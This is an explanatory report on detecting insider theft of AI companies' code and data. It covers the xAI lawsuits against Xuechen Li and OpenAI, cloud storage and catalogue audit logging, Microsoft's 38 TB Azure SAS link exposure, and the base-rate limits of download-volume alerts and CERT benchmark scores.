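xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, says it caught an insider much sooner than Google did. On 28 August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. By xAI's dates, the detection delay was 17 days. Li denies wrongdoing, and as of June 2026 the case was still going on. Most of the detail below comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), so it is one side's account.

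### From the upload to the log review

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI says his work on training Grok gave him access to components across all of its technology. According to the complaint, he copied the files on Friday 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. xAI alleges that he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on Monday 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate saying that he had returned all company documents and complied with his confidentiality agreement.

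xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August in "a routine review of logs" from security software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. By then Li had been gone for ten days and was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

The complaint does not explain why software meant to prevent exfiltration did not stop the transfer. xAI may have set it only to log this kind of upload, as administrators can do with Purview, which would be reasonable at a company whose engineers send code to outside services all day. The software may also have had a blocking rule that these files did not match, or have raised an alert that nobody opened. In any of these cases, it served as an access log, which xAI read after Li had left.

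The delay then depends on how often someone reads the log, and xAI does not say how often it did so. Assuming the reviewer recognised the entry, a review every weekday would have found the upload by the Monday on which Li resigned, and a weekly review would have found it by his last day at the latest. So either xAI reviewed these logs less than weekly or an earlier review missed the upload.

### What the log left open

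The log gave xAI enough evidence to email Li a demand letter the same day, stating that he had exfiltrated confidential data. The letter also asked him to describe the data in detail, provide a copy of whatever he still had, and explain any use or disclosure. xAI probably needed this information, even though lawyers routinely ask for it. When it sued 17 days later, it still described the destination as "one or more non-xAI physical or online storage systems" and said it was investigating the full extent of the copying.

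The complaint's account of the facts names no files. It refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies". A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) described the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". Neither description mentions model weights. A size rule designed for checkpoints might well have missed source code, as it would have missed Linwei Ding's documents at Google.

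Compression makes a log entry less informative, because the software may record only the archive's name, size and perhaps a hash. If investigators later found the same archive on Li's own computer, they could use the hash to prove the match, but not to identify the files inside. For that they would need the archive itself, or a separate record of which files the laptop had read just before creating it.

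The work laptop's log also doesn't record where a file goes after its first destination. In a later lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that Li downloaded the code from his personal cloud account to his own laptop. That transfer would not have involved any xAI machine. The cloud provider and Li's own laptop might have records of it, but xAI needed Li's consent or a court's help to see them.

xAI first sought Li's consent to search his devices and accounts, and on 18 August, after several days of negotiation, he authorised forensic experts to copy them. xAI says he did not supply the password for the most important account, the one to which he had uploaded the files, and that he had changed that password on 11 August after receiving the demand letter. It also says that when it examined his devices it found accounts he had not disclosed, some of which had received xAI material. His lawyer replied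 that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts.

If this version of events is right, xAI's log had not shown everywhere the files went. The demand letter had also alerted Li before anyone had secured the account. Waiting for a court order would have avoided that early warning, but the order came 22 days after the letter, and the files could have been copied widely in that time. There may be no good way to avoid both the warning and the delay once the files are in someone else's account.

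### Keeping logs out of reach

xAI does not say in its complaint which machine held the system logs that Li allegedly deleted. His work laptop seems most likely, since xAI says he copied the files from it. A laptop normally keeps its logs on its own disk, and a user with administrator rights can usually delete them.

Monitoring software can avoid this weakness by immediately copying each new record to a separate server. Wiping the laptop then destroys only the local copy. To keep the server's administrators from editing the records, a company can use an append-only store, which accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones, at least until a date set in advance.

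A hash chain adds a way to detect tampering. The store computes a hash for each record from the record's contents and the previous record's hash:

hash(n) = H(record(n), hash(n − 1))

Changing an old record changes its hash and therefore every later hash. An auditor who has kept a recent hash somewhere else can recompute the chain and see that the hashes no longer match. Without that outside copy, someone who controlled the store could rewrite a record and recompute all the hashes after it, or remove the newest records and leave a shorter chain that still looked valid.

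xAI found its evidence in the security software's logs after the alleged deletion, so that software evidently kept its records somewhere Li could not reach or did not think to look. The complaint does not say where.

Separate storage also has limits. An offline laptop has to hold its records until it reconnects, and a user could delete them before then. Numbering the records helps, because a gap in the sequence shows that something is missing. If the monitoring software stops running, it sends no records. The server can treat this as a warning, but laptops also stop sending records whenever people close them. An append-only store also preserves whatever it receives, including a misleading file name.

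### Checks on departing staff

xAI says that it relied on the signed certificate and let Li leave "without any further investigation into his conduct". It had a legal reason to say so, because it accused Li of fraud and therefore had to show that his false statement had misled it. As a description of security practice, the admission is unflattering. The upload was three days old when Li resigned and a week old when he signed. The certificate also gave xAI a right to inspect his personal systems on reasonable request, but the complaint describes no such request before 11 August.

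Searching the transfer log whenever someone resigns would have added little work. At a company with 1,000 employees, a fifth of whom leave each year, about four people leave each week, few enough for an analyst to check each person's uploads to outside accounts. Because it covers so few people, this search can tolerate far more false alarms than continuous monitoring of the whole workforce. It is best done on the day of resignation rather than the last day, while the employee still has a company laptop to return and a reason to cooperate. For Li, it could have cut the delay from 17 days to three, though it would not have prevented the copying.

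The search also has to go back far enough. Linwei Ding finished his main series of uploads from Google 238 days before he resigned, so a 90-day search would have missed the whole series. A check on departing staff also doesn't catch people who copy files and stay.

The log also covers only the channels the company records. In its answer to xAI's later lawsuit against it, OpenAI (2025) alleged that xAI has staff use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and kept sending company information to some of them after they left. If the allegation is true, a search of the work laptop's log would have missed part of what departing staff still held.

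### The case against Li

The day before xAI sued, the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room and seized phones, computers and a flash drive, according to Li's filings. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a collection of posts from a law firm that has followed both lawsuits, reports that the authorities have formally told him he is the subject of a criminal investigation.

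On 2 September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and to list every personal device, account or place where xAI's confidential information was or had been. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information. Lin found the evidence sufficient for a temporary order, which requires much less than proof at trial. Li's lawyer had conceded that some order would follow.

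The list would have filled many of the gaps in xAI's log, but Li invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. His lawyers argued that identifying accounts and devices would amount to admitting he had possessed and moved stolen data. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to respond to xAI's questions but could claim the right on each one separately. She also let xAI start seeking records from third parties, and a cloud provider's logs do not depend on Li's memory or cooperation.

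xAI says that Li had already confessed. According to the complaint, he admitted in meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files and deleted logs, and he put this in a handwritten statement. Konduparty (2026), reporting in June 2026, wrote that xAI was still pursuing the case and that Li denied wrongdoing in it.

### The case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. The suit covered Li and several others, including Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied source code to a personal device before joining OpenAI.

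OpenAI replied that it had not asked Li to download anything, that he had not transferred the code to it, and that he had not told it about the download. xAI had pointed to a link that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li the day before the alleged copying. OpenAI said the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload files to it. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) also noted that xAI itself alleged an upload to Li's "personal cloud account", so xAI's own evidence did not trace the files beyond Li.

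OpenAI also said that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI what information was missing so they could look for it, and that xAI had not responded. A list of file hashes would have let OpenAI search its systems for exact copies without seeing the contents, but xAI could have supplied one only if it knew which files Li had taken.

Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote, in an order quoted by Courthouse News. The federal statute also covers acquiring a secret by improper means, so evidence of copying could be enough against Li. For its claims against OpenAI, xAI needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had itself acquired or used the secrets, or had induced someone to steal them.

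The restraining order had made one of those arguments harder to support. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, so he never worked there, and Beck Reed Riden note that this left no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated enough before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

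xAI's amended complaint centred on a claim that Li had disclosed secrets during recruitment discussions. A file transfer log is no help with that, since a conversation doesn't move a file. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to divulge anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Asking a candidate about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she reasoned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarises its argument that Lin misapplied the statute and improperly discounted supporting allegations from former employees.

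Even with a perfect record of the copying, xAI would have struggled to show that OpenAI used the files. The best evidence would be in OpenAI's code and development history, and a company normally gets access to a rival's internal records only after its suit survives a motion to dismiss. This is hard on a company whose secrets have reached a competitor. But if the standard were lower, a company could force a rival through an expensive investigation whenever a new hire had kept old files, and California law strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs.

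Courts have sometimes accepted indirect evidence. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which a start-up demonstrated advanced self-driving features ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. An expert said the start-up could not have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. In another case, the rival's software had the same odd bugs as the original. Speed is weaker evidence in AI, where many developers release new capabilities every few months. Shared quirks might be better evidence, and a developer could deliberately add harmless ones to its code. But most of a competitor's training code never leaves its own servers, so an outsider would rarely see them.

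## Storage and catalogue logs, and Microsoft's exposed 38 terabytes

Google and xAI found their evidence in records of what staff had uploaded from work laptops. Those records don't show data copied directly from cloud storage. To trace that kind of copy, an organisation relies on the logs of its data catalogue and of the underlying storage service, which each record a different part of the same read.

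### One read through Unity Catalog

Databricks sells a platform for storing and analysing data, and Unity Catalog is its data catalogue. Suppose a researcher wants to read a 500 GB training dataset that the catalogue lists as a table. The data sit in Amazon S3, the object storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), as 1,000 files of 500 MB each, and the researcher's program runs outside Databricks. Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access* describes how such a program gets access:

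1. The program sends the catalogue the table's ID and the operation it wants (reading, or reading and writing). It also sends a token that identifies a user, a group or a service principal, which is an account for software.
2. The catalogue checks whether that identity may use the table from outside. An administrator must also have turned on external access for the catalogue as a whole, which is off by default, according to Databricks' *temporary-table-credentials command group*.
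3. The catalogue issues a short-lived credential for the storage location that holds the table.
4. The program presents the credential to S3 and fetches the files directly, without going through a Databricks machine.

The catalogue's audit log records the request and the grant. Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference*, which describes Databricks on Microsoft's cloud, lists Unity Catalog actions among the events Databricks logs. The file reads appear only in S3's two types of log. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit service, is better for identifying who made a request, while server access logs are better for measuring how much data moved. The S3 fields below come mainly from AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* and *Logging options for Amazon S3*.

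| | Catalogue audit log | CloudTrail | S3 server access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for | Each credential request | Each file request | Each file request |
| Identity | User or service principal | Role, session and access key | Requester, in less detail |
| Object | Table | Bucket (storage area) and file name | Bucket and file name |
| Time and network address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes read | No | For some requests | Yes |

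The catalogue can't log the number of bytes because it issues the credential before the program reads anything. Its entry looks the same whether the program fetches one file, all 1,000, or the whole dataset several times before the credential expires. S3's log would have at least 1,000 entries for a complete read, and more if the program fetched each file in parts. An investigator with only the catalogue's log can't tell which of the files the researcher could reach were the ones the researcher took.

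The storage log has the opposite weakness. The program gives S3 a temporary credential, so the CloudTrail entry contains a role, a session and a key, but not necessarily the researcher's name. To find the name, an investigator has to match the reads to an entry in the catalogue's log. If the catalogue kept an identifier for the key, the match is exact. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by table and time, which becomes unreliable when ten people are reading the same table.

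Checkpoints and image collections are files rather than tables. Databricks can now issue temporary credentials for these files too, under the same access controls and audit trail, but it describes the feature as a public preview, or test release.

Anyone whose AWS permissions already cover the bucket, such as a cloud administrator, can read directly from S3, and the catalogue has no record of those reads. If all normal reads of a bucket go through the catalogue, even a small read by any role other than the catalogue's own deserves attention. The exceptions are backups and maintenance jobs, which should be few enough to list.

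### Default settings

CloudTrail automatically records actions on buckets, such as creating one or changing its access policy, and AWS keeps 90 days of this history free of charge. Requests for the files inside are "data events", which CloudTrail does not record by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Logging them costs extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The owner also has to set up server access logs for each bucket.

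Google Cloud Storage divides its logs in much the same way. Google logs configuration changes, and customers can't turn that off. It records reads in "Data Access" logs, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists as disabled by default. Its usage logs resemble S3's server access logs and also need setting up.

The best account of logging in Azure Storage, Microsoft's equivalent, is *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published in 2023 by the cloud security company Wiz. It explains that customers had to enable logging separately for each storage account and pay according to the number of requests. By default, Azure kept only aggregate figures, for up to 93 days. These could show that someone had used a certain type of credential on an account, but not which files they had taken.

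A company that keeps private models on a hosting site such as Hugging Face should check whether the site's audit log records downloads or only changes to members and settings. It can test this by downloading a model and looking for an entry in the log. If no entry appears, the company can't use that log to work out who copied its weights.

| Log | Delay | Charge | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail data events | About 5 minutes | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage | As long as the owner chooses |
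| S3 server access log | A few hours | Storage only, if sent to a bucket | As long as the owner chooses |
| Google Data Access log | Seconds | By volume, after 50 GiB free each month | 30 days, adjustable from 1 to 3,650 |
| Google usage log | Up to about 75 minutes | Storage only | As long as the owner chooses |

### What logging every read costs

Providers charge for data events because there are so many of them, and this probably explains the defaults. The charge is small for large files. A program that read the K2 Team's largest dataset (8.37 TB) from S3 in 8 MB parts would generate about a million events, which cost about a dollar to log. The charge is higher for a dataset of many small files, and a training job that read a billion images one at a time would add $1,000 for each pass through the dataset.

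Logging checkpoint writes also adds to the bill. If a cluster of 100,000 processors wrote checkpoints at the rate MLCommons estimates, in parts of 100 MB, it would generate 145 million events a day, which would cost about $145 to log. An organisation with such a cluster can afford this. It could reduce the cost by logging only read requests, since a thief has to read the files to copy them, but it would then have no record of someone overwriting a model with a tampered version.

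### Late and missing entries

A fast copy of 2 TB takes 27 minutes. Google's audit entries, and usually CloudTrail's, arrive early enough for someone to act before the copy finishes, but S3's server access logs normally arrive afterwards. In June 2026, AWS began letting customers send these logs to its monitoring service and set alarms on them (*Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs*, 2026). But AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that logs sent this way also arrive "within a few hours", so the alarms are better suited to starting an investigation than to stopping a copy.

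AWS also delivers server access logs on a "best-effort" basis. It says that it rarely loses entries, but that customers should not treat the log as a complete record of requests. S3 may miss some requests for about an hour after an owner turns logging on. CloudTrail is stronger evidence in a dispute because AWS provides signatures or hashes that show whether anyone has altered a CloudTrail log file, but provides none for server access logs.

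CloudTrail leaves out requests with invalid credentials, which appear only in the server access log. If a company routes traffic to S3 through a private network gateway, neither log shows the requests that the gateway's policy refused. None of these requests moved data, but repeated failures can be the first sign of an intruder trying credentials.

Missing byte counts are a more serious problem for anyone measuring a theft. CloudTrail includes byte counts only for some operations, in an optional field. AWS publishes a sample query that adds up each user's downloads from that field, but it counts missing values as zero, so a volume alarm based on it would use totals that are too low by an unknown amount. The server access log has the missing figures, so an investigator may need CloudTrail to identify the user and the server access log to find the size of the download.

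Google's audit log doesn't always identify an insider who downloads a file. When a signed-in user downloads a file in a browser, outside Google's own management console, Google removes the user's email address and IP address from the entry. The log also omits access to public files. Google suggests usage logs for both cases. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* lists the network address and the number of bytes among their fields, but no user identity. A company that needs a name for every download therefore has to make staff use another method, for instance by blocking the storage site in the browser with a DLP rule.

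Some of the fields are particularly useful for spotting a copy from one cloud account to another. Google's audit entry for certain copies includes the destination bucket. CloudTrail records both account numbers when the requester belongs to a different AWS account, and AWS provides a query that lists such requests. Since February 2026, S3's server access logs have shown which AWS region a request came from, according to AWS (2026). AWS presents this as a way to cut costs, but a read from a region where the company has no machines is a good reason to investigate.

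### How long the entries last

Google Cloud says it keeps records of configuration changes for 400 days but deletes records of reads after 30 days unless the customer sets a longer period. Thirty days would have covered xAI's 17-day delay in the Li case, but not the 19 months that Google had to search for Linwei Ding's uploads. Google Cloud charges $0.01 per GiB per month after the first 30 days, so keeping 100 GiB of records for another 18 months costs $18.

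On AWS, the logs are files in the customer's bucket, and they stay there until the customer deletes them. AWS's guide to CloudTrail suggests keeping them for seven years but moving them to archive storage after six months. Investigators would have to restore archived files before searching them. That is a reasonable compromise for most companies, but in a case like Ding's, investigators would have to restore the files for most of the period under investigation.

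People who control a log's settings can also create gaps in it. Google lets a company turn on read logging for the whole organisation, and the administrator of a single project then can't turn it off. However, Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that a project's administrator can still exempt particular accounts, in which case Google writes no entries for them. An engineer might exempt a busy training account just to save money, leaving the account that reads the most data unlogged, so someone outside the project should review the exemptions regularly.

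### Accounts that several people share

Even a complete and timely log may not identify a person. Training jobs commonly run under a service account, because a job that lasts for weeks shouldn't depend on one engineer's login. If 40 engineers can submit jobs under the same account, any of them could be responsible for a given read in the storage log. The IP address may identify the machine, but on a cluster many people's jobs run on the same machines.

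A catalogue's log doesn't necessarily identify who read the data. The temporary credentials that Databricks issues carry the privileges of whichever identity an administrator used to configure the connection. If the administrator connects an analysis tool under a single service principal, everyone who uses the tool appears in the catalogue's log as that service principal, and matching that log with the storage log doesn't recover a name. The shared identity also needs access to every table that any of its users needs, so each user can reach more than their own work requires.

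Companies can restore the missing name in several ways. On AWS, engineers can use a shared role in separate sessions that carry their own names, and CloudTrail records the session along with the role. For automated jobs, the scheduler (the software that starts them) can record who submitted each one. That record is useful only if the company keeps it as long as the storage log and both include the same job number or a precise time.

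Google lets the calling program attach up to four extra labels to a request, such as a user ID, a job name or a reason for access, and copies them into the audit entry. This is an easy fix when users are honest, but someone who controls the program can write in a colleague's ID. Investigators can therefore use a label as a lead, but not as proof that the person it names made the request.

### How a signed link works

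Signed links make the problem worse because anyone who has the link can use it. They are convenient for sharing large files with people who have no account at the company, and all the major storage services offer them. Azure's version is the Shared Access Signature, or SAS.

Each Azure storage account has a secret key that gives full access to everything in it. To create the most common type of link, an Account SAS, a user chooses what it covers (up to the whole account), what it allows (from reading to full control) and when it expires. The user's browser downloads the account key and calculates a signature:

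signature = F(account key, coverage + permissions + expiry date)

F is a keyed hash function, so its result depends on a secret key as well as on the text. The link contains the address, the chosen terms and the signature, but not the key. When someone opens the link, Azure recalculates the signature from those terms with its own copy of the key. If the two signatures match and the expiry date has not passed, Azure allows the request. Someone who changed "read" to "write" or moved the expiry date would need a new signature, which they could not calculate without the key.

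Azure does not need a list of valid links for this check, and as of Wiz's 2023 account it did not keep one. Wiz points out that the signing is not an Azure event because it happens in the user's browser. An administrator therefore could not look up how many links existed, who had made them or when they expired. The storage account also looked private to anyone who inspected its settings. Fetching the key requires a request to Azure, which the owner can block, but someone who already has the key can sign any number of links offline.

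Turning on read logging helps only partly. Azure's entry for a request made with a link includes the signing key and the permissions, but the link doesn't identify the person using it. Unused links don't appear in the log. To cancel a single Account SAS, the owner has to replace the account key, which breaks every other link signed with that key.

### Microsoft's link on GitHub

Microsoft's AI research division published open-source image recognition models through a GitHub repository. Its instructions included a signed Azure link for downloading the models. The link covered the entire storage account and granted full control instead of read-only access. Besides the models, the account held 38 TB of private data. According to Wiz, this included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

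The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, the expiry date changed to 6 October 2051. The signature covers the expiry date, so simply editing the date in the link would have made it invalid. Someone with access to the key must have signed a new link, and could have reviewed what it gave access to at the same time.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for exposed storage and reported it to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, 1,067 days after the link first appeared. Microsoft cancelled the link two days later, more than 28 years before it was due to expire. Wiz disclosed the exposure publicly on 18 September.

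Microsoft's own scanner, which regularly rescans the full history of the company's public repositories, had already detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft did not say when, so it is unclear how much of the 1,067 days a correct decision would have avoided. GitHub runs a separate scan for leaked credentials, but Microsoft's rule for it at the time flagged only links to especially sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys.

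The scanner's detection is the most useful part for a defender, because a scan of published code doesn't depend on the storage log and can find a dangerous link before anyone has used it. The weak point was the handling of the result. A link in a repository that exists to share models looks harmless, and the reviewer or the software would have had to read the link's terms to notice that it covered a whole account for 30 years.

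### Whether anyone else used it

Microsoft finished its investigation in August 2023 and concluded that there was "no risk to customers". It said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The claim about internal services is hard to reconcile with the passwords to Microsoft services that Wiz reported finding, unless they no longer worked or gave access to nothing important. Microsoft's account does not cover whether anyone other than Wiz had downloaded the files, or whether read logging had been on for the storage account.

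If the account had only Azure's default figures, they would have gone back 93 days, to 21 March 2023, which is less than a tenth of the time the link had been public. Because those figures are totals for each type of credential, they also would not have distinguished downloads of the models from downloads of the backups.

A full log would have been much better, but suspicious reads would have been hard to identify by user or volume. Microsoft had invited the public to use the link, so reads by unknown people from unfamiliar addresses were normal. Copying all 38 TB would have taken more than eight hours at ten gigabits per second and might have stood out, but the download of a tiny password file would have been much harder to notice. File names would have been the best clue, because strangers were expected to download published models but not to open employees' backups. A rule that flagged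 any use of the link outside the models' folder would have had almost no false positives, but someone would have had to know that the link reached outside that folder to write it.

Full control also allowed anyone with the link to replace the models. Wiz noted that the models' file format can run code when a program loads the file, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in a model and reached everyone who downloaded it. To detect this, Microsoft would have needed a log of writes, not just reads, going back to 2020, or hashes of the original files to compare with the files in storage.

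### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft said there was no vulnerability in Azure Storage or the SAS feature and treated the incident as a mishandled secret, so its main changes in 2023 were aimed at finding leaked links. It fixed the fault that had led to the false positive, and extended the GitHub rule to cover any link that lasts too long or grants excessive permissions, whatever it points to. It also promised further work on Azure's default settings. None of the changes it announced at the time gave administrators a central list of the links their staff had signed.

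Microsoft also published advice, including a maximum life of one hour for every link. The link on GitHub, as renewed in 2021, was meant to last about 30 years. An hour is too short for a public download page. Wiz's suggestion to keep files for outsiders in a separate storage account suits that case better, because even the most permissive link would then expose nothing private. For sharing with particular people, Wiz recommended a type of link that Azure ties to its creator's identity and limits to seven days. The owner can also tie a link to a policy stored in Azure, then withdraw the policy without replacing the account key.

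Microsoft has since said that using an over-permissive link to reach other people's data breaks the rules of its reward programme, and that researchers may report the link without using it. Trend Micro published these comments after its own research into such links. This policy may reduce how many harmless reads an investigator has to explain, but a report may also arrive without evidence of what the link exposes, leaving the owner to work that out.

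Google's storage service lets a company trace a leaked link to its original recipient. The company signs a separate link for each recipient and includes a different audit label in each one. The signature covers the label, so changing the label breaks the link. The audit log then shows whose link each reader used. It doesn't show who the reader was, since the recipient may have forwarded the link or lost it.

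## Alerts on unusual download volume

A storage log can show how much data each account read in a day, but somebody still has to decide what amount should trigger an alert. Security products compare a person's downloads with a fixed limit, with the person's own past downloads, or with colleagues' downloads, and often combine these methods.

### The three rules

The simplest alert uses a fixed limit. *Microsoft 365 Mass download by a single user* (Songer, 2021) flags anyone who downloads more than 50 files within a minute. The limit applies to each person separately, unlike a cap on a data centre's total outgoing traffic. The alert works from an employee's first day, and an analyst can see at once why it went off. However, it uses the same limit for a payroll clerk and a data engineer.

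A personal baseline sets a separate alert threshold for each user. In an example from Egnyte, a file-sharing company, the software predicts that a user will open or download 30 files in a day, so 35 files count as an anomaly and 25 do not. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, does something similar for S3. AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* lists the user, the location, the storage bucket and the number of requests among the factors GuardDuty tracks, but not the number of bytes. Splunk's *AWS Exfiltration via Anomalous GetObject API Activity* also counts read requests, in ten-minute windows. Request counts are a poor measure of volume because they depend on how much data each request fetches. Copying the 1.55 TB of Kimi K3 would take about 194,000 requests in 8 MB parts but 15,500 in 100 MB parts.

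The third rule needs a definition of "colleagues". Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes three: people who use the same file-sharing sites, people close together in the organisation chart, and people with similar job titles. Other products combine the rules. The security company Proofpoint uses both the user's own median and the whole organisation's median, according to its *Anomaly Detection*.

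One of Microsoft's cloud security products no longer raises an alert for mass downloads by default. It now logs them as "behaviors", low-fidelity records that investigators can search. Microsoft says it made the change to reduce false positives. Customers who still want an alert can write their own rule, and Microsoft's example rule covers only a short list of named users.

### Why machine learning staff are hard to monitor

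All three rules work best when harmless downloads are small or regular, but in machine learning they are often large and irregular. A training job that makes three passes over the K2 Team's largest dataset reads about 25 TB. If the same account also copied the team's largest model (758 GB), its total would rise by only 3%. A fixed limit low enough to catch the copy would also trigger an alert for every such job.

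A personal baseline is unreliable when someone's download volume is irregular. A researcher might read 10 GB on most days but 5 TB on one day in 20, when starting a training run. A rule based on the researcher's median would flag each of those runs, or about 12 days a year. With 500 such researchers, that makes about 6,000 false alerts a year. A rule based on the researcher's busiest previous day would set the threshold at 5 TB, and downloading three copies of Kimi K3 would not trigger an alert. New staff have no download history to set a baseline from, and the baseline for people who change projects reflects their old work.

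Comparing a user's download volume with that of colleagues is not much better, because people with the same job title do very different work. One team member may prepare the data for everyone else and read 100 times as much as they do. If the team's jobs run under a shared service account, there is no obvious account to compare it with.

Counting distinct files instead of total bytes removes the effect of repeated passes over a dataset. Each training job's configuration lists the data it needs, so a company can flag a job account that reads anything else, or that reads from an unfamiliar machine, whatever the volume. Researchers exploring data by hand have no such list, so their unusual downloads are harder to detect.

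### The base-rate problem

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alerts, because theft is so rare. Take a company with 2,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, and suppose it checks each person's total every day. That makes 500,000 user-days. Suppose also that there are two thefts a year, each on a single day, and that the rule detects 90% of thefts with a false-positive rate of 1%:

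true alerts = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

false alerts = 0.01 × 499,998 ≈ 5,000

Analysts would get 20 false alerts every working day, and only about one alert in 2,800 would be a theft. Better detection would hardly help, since even a perfect rule would add only 0.2 true alerts a year. For half of the alerts to be real, there could be only 1.8 false ones, which requires a false-positive rate of

1.8 / 499,998 ≈ 3.6 per million

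It would also be hard to show that a rule is this good. By a standard rule of thumb, the company would need about 830,000 harmless user-days without a false alert, or 20 months of its data, to be 95% confident that the false-alert rate was below 3.6 per million.

Most companies don't need a target as strict as an even split, though. At 100 false alerts per million user-days, analysts would get 50 a year, or about one a week. Nearly all would be false, but a small team could investigate each one properly.

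Describing a detector as "99.9% accurate" means very little unless the reader knows what the software is counting. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used to detect insider threats since 2018. It notes that at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per event, a company with ten million logged events a day would get 10,000 alerts a day.

### The CERT datasets

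Few companies will publish logs of their staff's activity, let alone logs with the thefts marked. Many researchers therefore test detectors on the synthetic CERT insider threat datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData created for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) explains how the generator works. It simulates a large organisation over 500 days and writes the records that monitoring software on each workstation would produce, such as logons, emails, web visits, file access and USB drive use. Every simulated employee has colleagues, friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and these affect one another. For example, if a colleague is laid off, an employee's job satisfaction falls and the employee becomes less punctual. The makers then add a few thefts and other attacks, which they wrote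 with advice from counter-intelligence experts. In one, an employee angry about layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox. In another, an employee emails files home over three months.

According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 of the dataset has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 malicious ones by 70 insiders. Version r5.2 has 2,000 employees and 79.9 million activities, including 10,306 malicious ones by 99 insiders. The most realistic version in common use, r6.2, has 4,000 employees and only five insiders.

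*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used these data. Nearly half relied on r4.2, where one employee in 14 is an insider, and fewer than a quarter used r6.2, where one in 800 is. The review calls the result a "performance bubble", and the base rates support that description. r4.2 has about 500,000 user-days, including weekends, which is the same as the company above, but it has 70 insiders instead of two.

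Changing version doesn't automatically solve this, because the rarity of attacks also depends on how researchers divide the logs. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) divided them into short sequences of activity. Its training data had one malicious sequence for every 510 normal ones in r6.2 and one for every 1,750 in r5.2, so malicious sequences were less rare in r6.2, the version with five insiders.

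### What the scores mean

Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a best precision of 95.3% on r4.2 and 94.5% on r5.2. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Suppose a detector with 95.3% precision finds 90% of attacks. Its false-positive rate is about 10 per million if the test data keep the original mix of activities in r4.2. If the researchers balanced the test data so that half the examples are attacks, the rate is 4.4%, which would mean 22,000 false alerts a year at the example company. A customer can't tell from the precision alone which rate to expect.

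Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful. The same website lists a method with 98% accuracy on CERT, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% of the activities in r4.2 correctly.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) has a more modest result. The F1 score combines precision with the share of insiders found, and its maximum is 1. The paper's main method scored about 22 times the baseline's 0.031, or roughly 0.68. If precision and the share found were equal, the method would miss about a third of the insiders, and about a third of the people it flagged would be innocent. The baseline raised only 0.42 false alerts a day but found almost no insiders, so a low false-positive rate isn't enough either.

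Some tests exclude ordinary users, which removes most of the difficulty of detecting insiders. *Log2Sig* (2025) tested its method on 30 users already known to have behaved anomalously, and rebalanced the data with artificial examples of the rare class. This kind of test can show whether a method distinguishes an insider's bad days from the good ones, but not how often it would falsely flag the other 970 employees in r4.2.

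### Whether the scores carry over to a real company

Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the harmless activity in CERT is too predictable, because the generator draws it at random from fixed probabilities, and that real staff behave in far more varied ways. A detector would then raise fewer false alerts on CERT than at a real company. They add that published false-positive rates are often around 1% even on this easier data, which they say would be unacceptable at Google.

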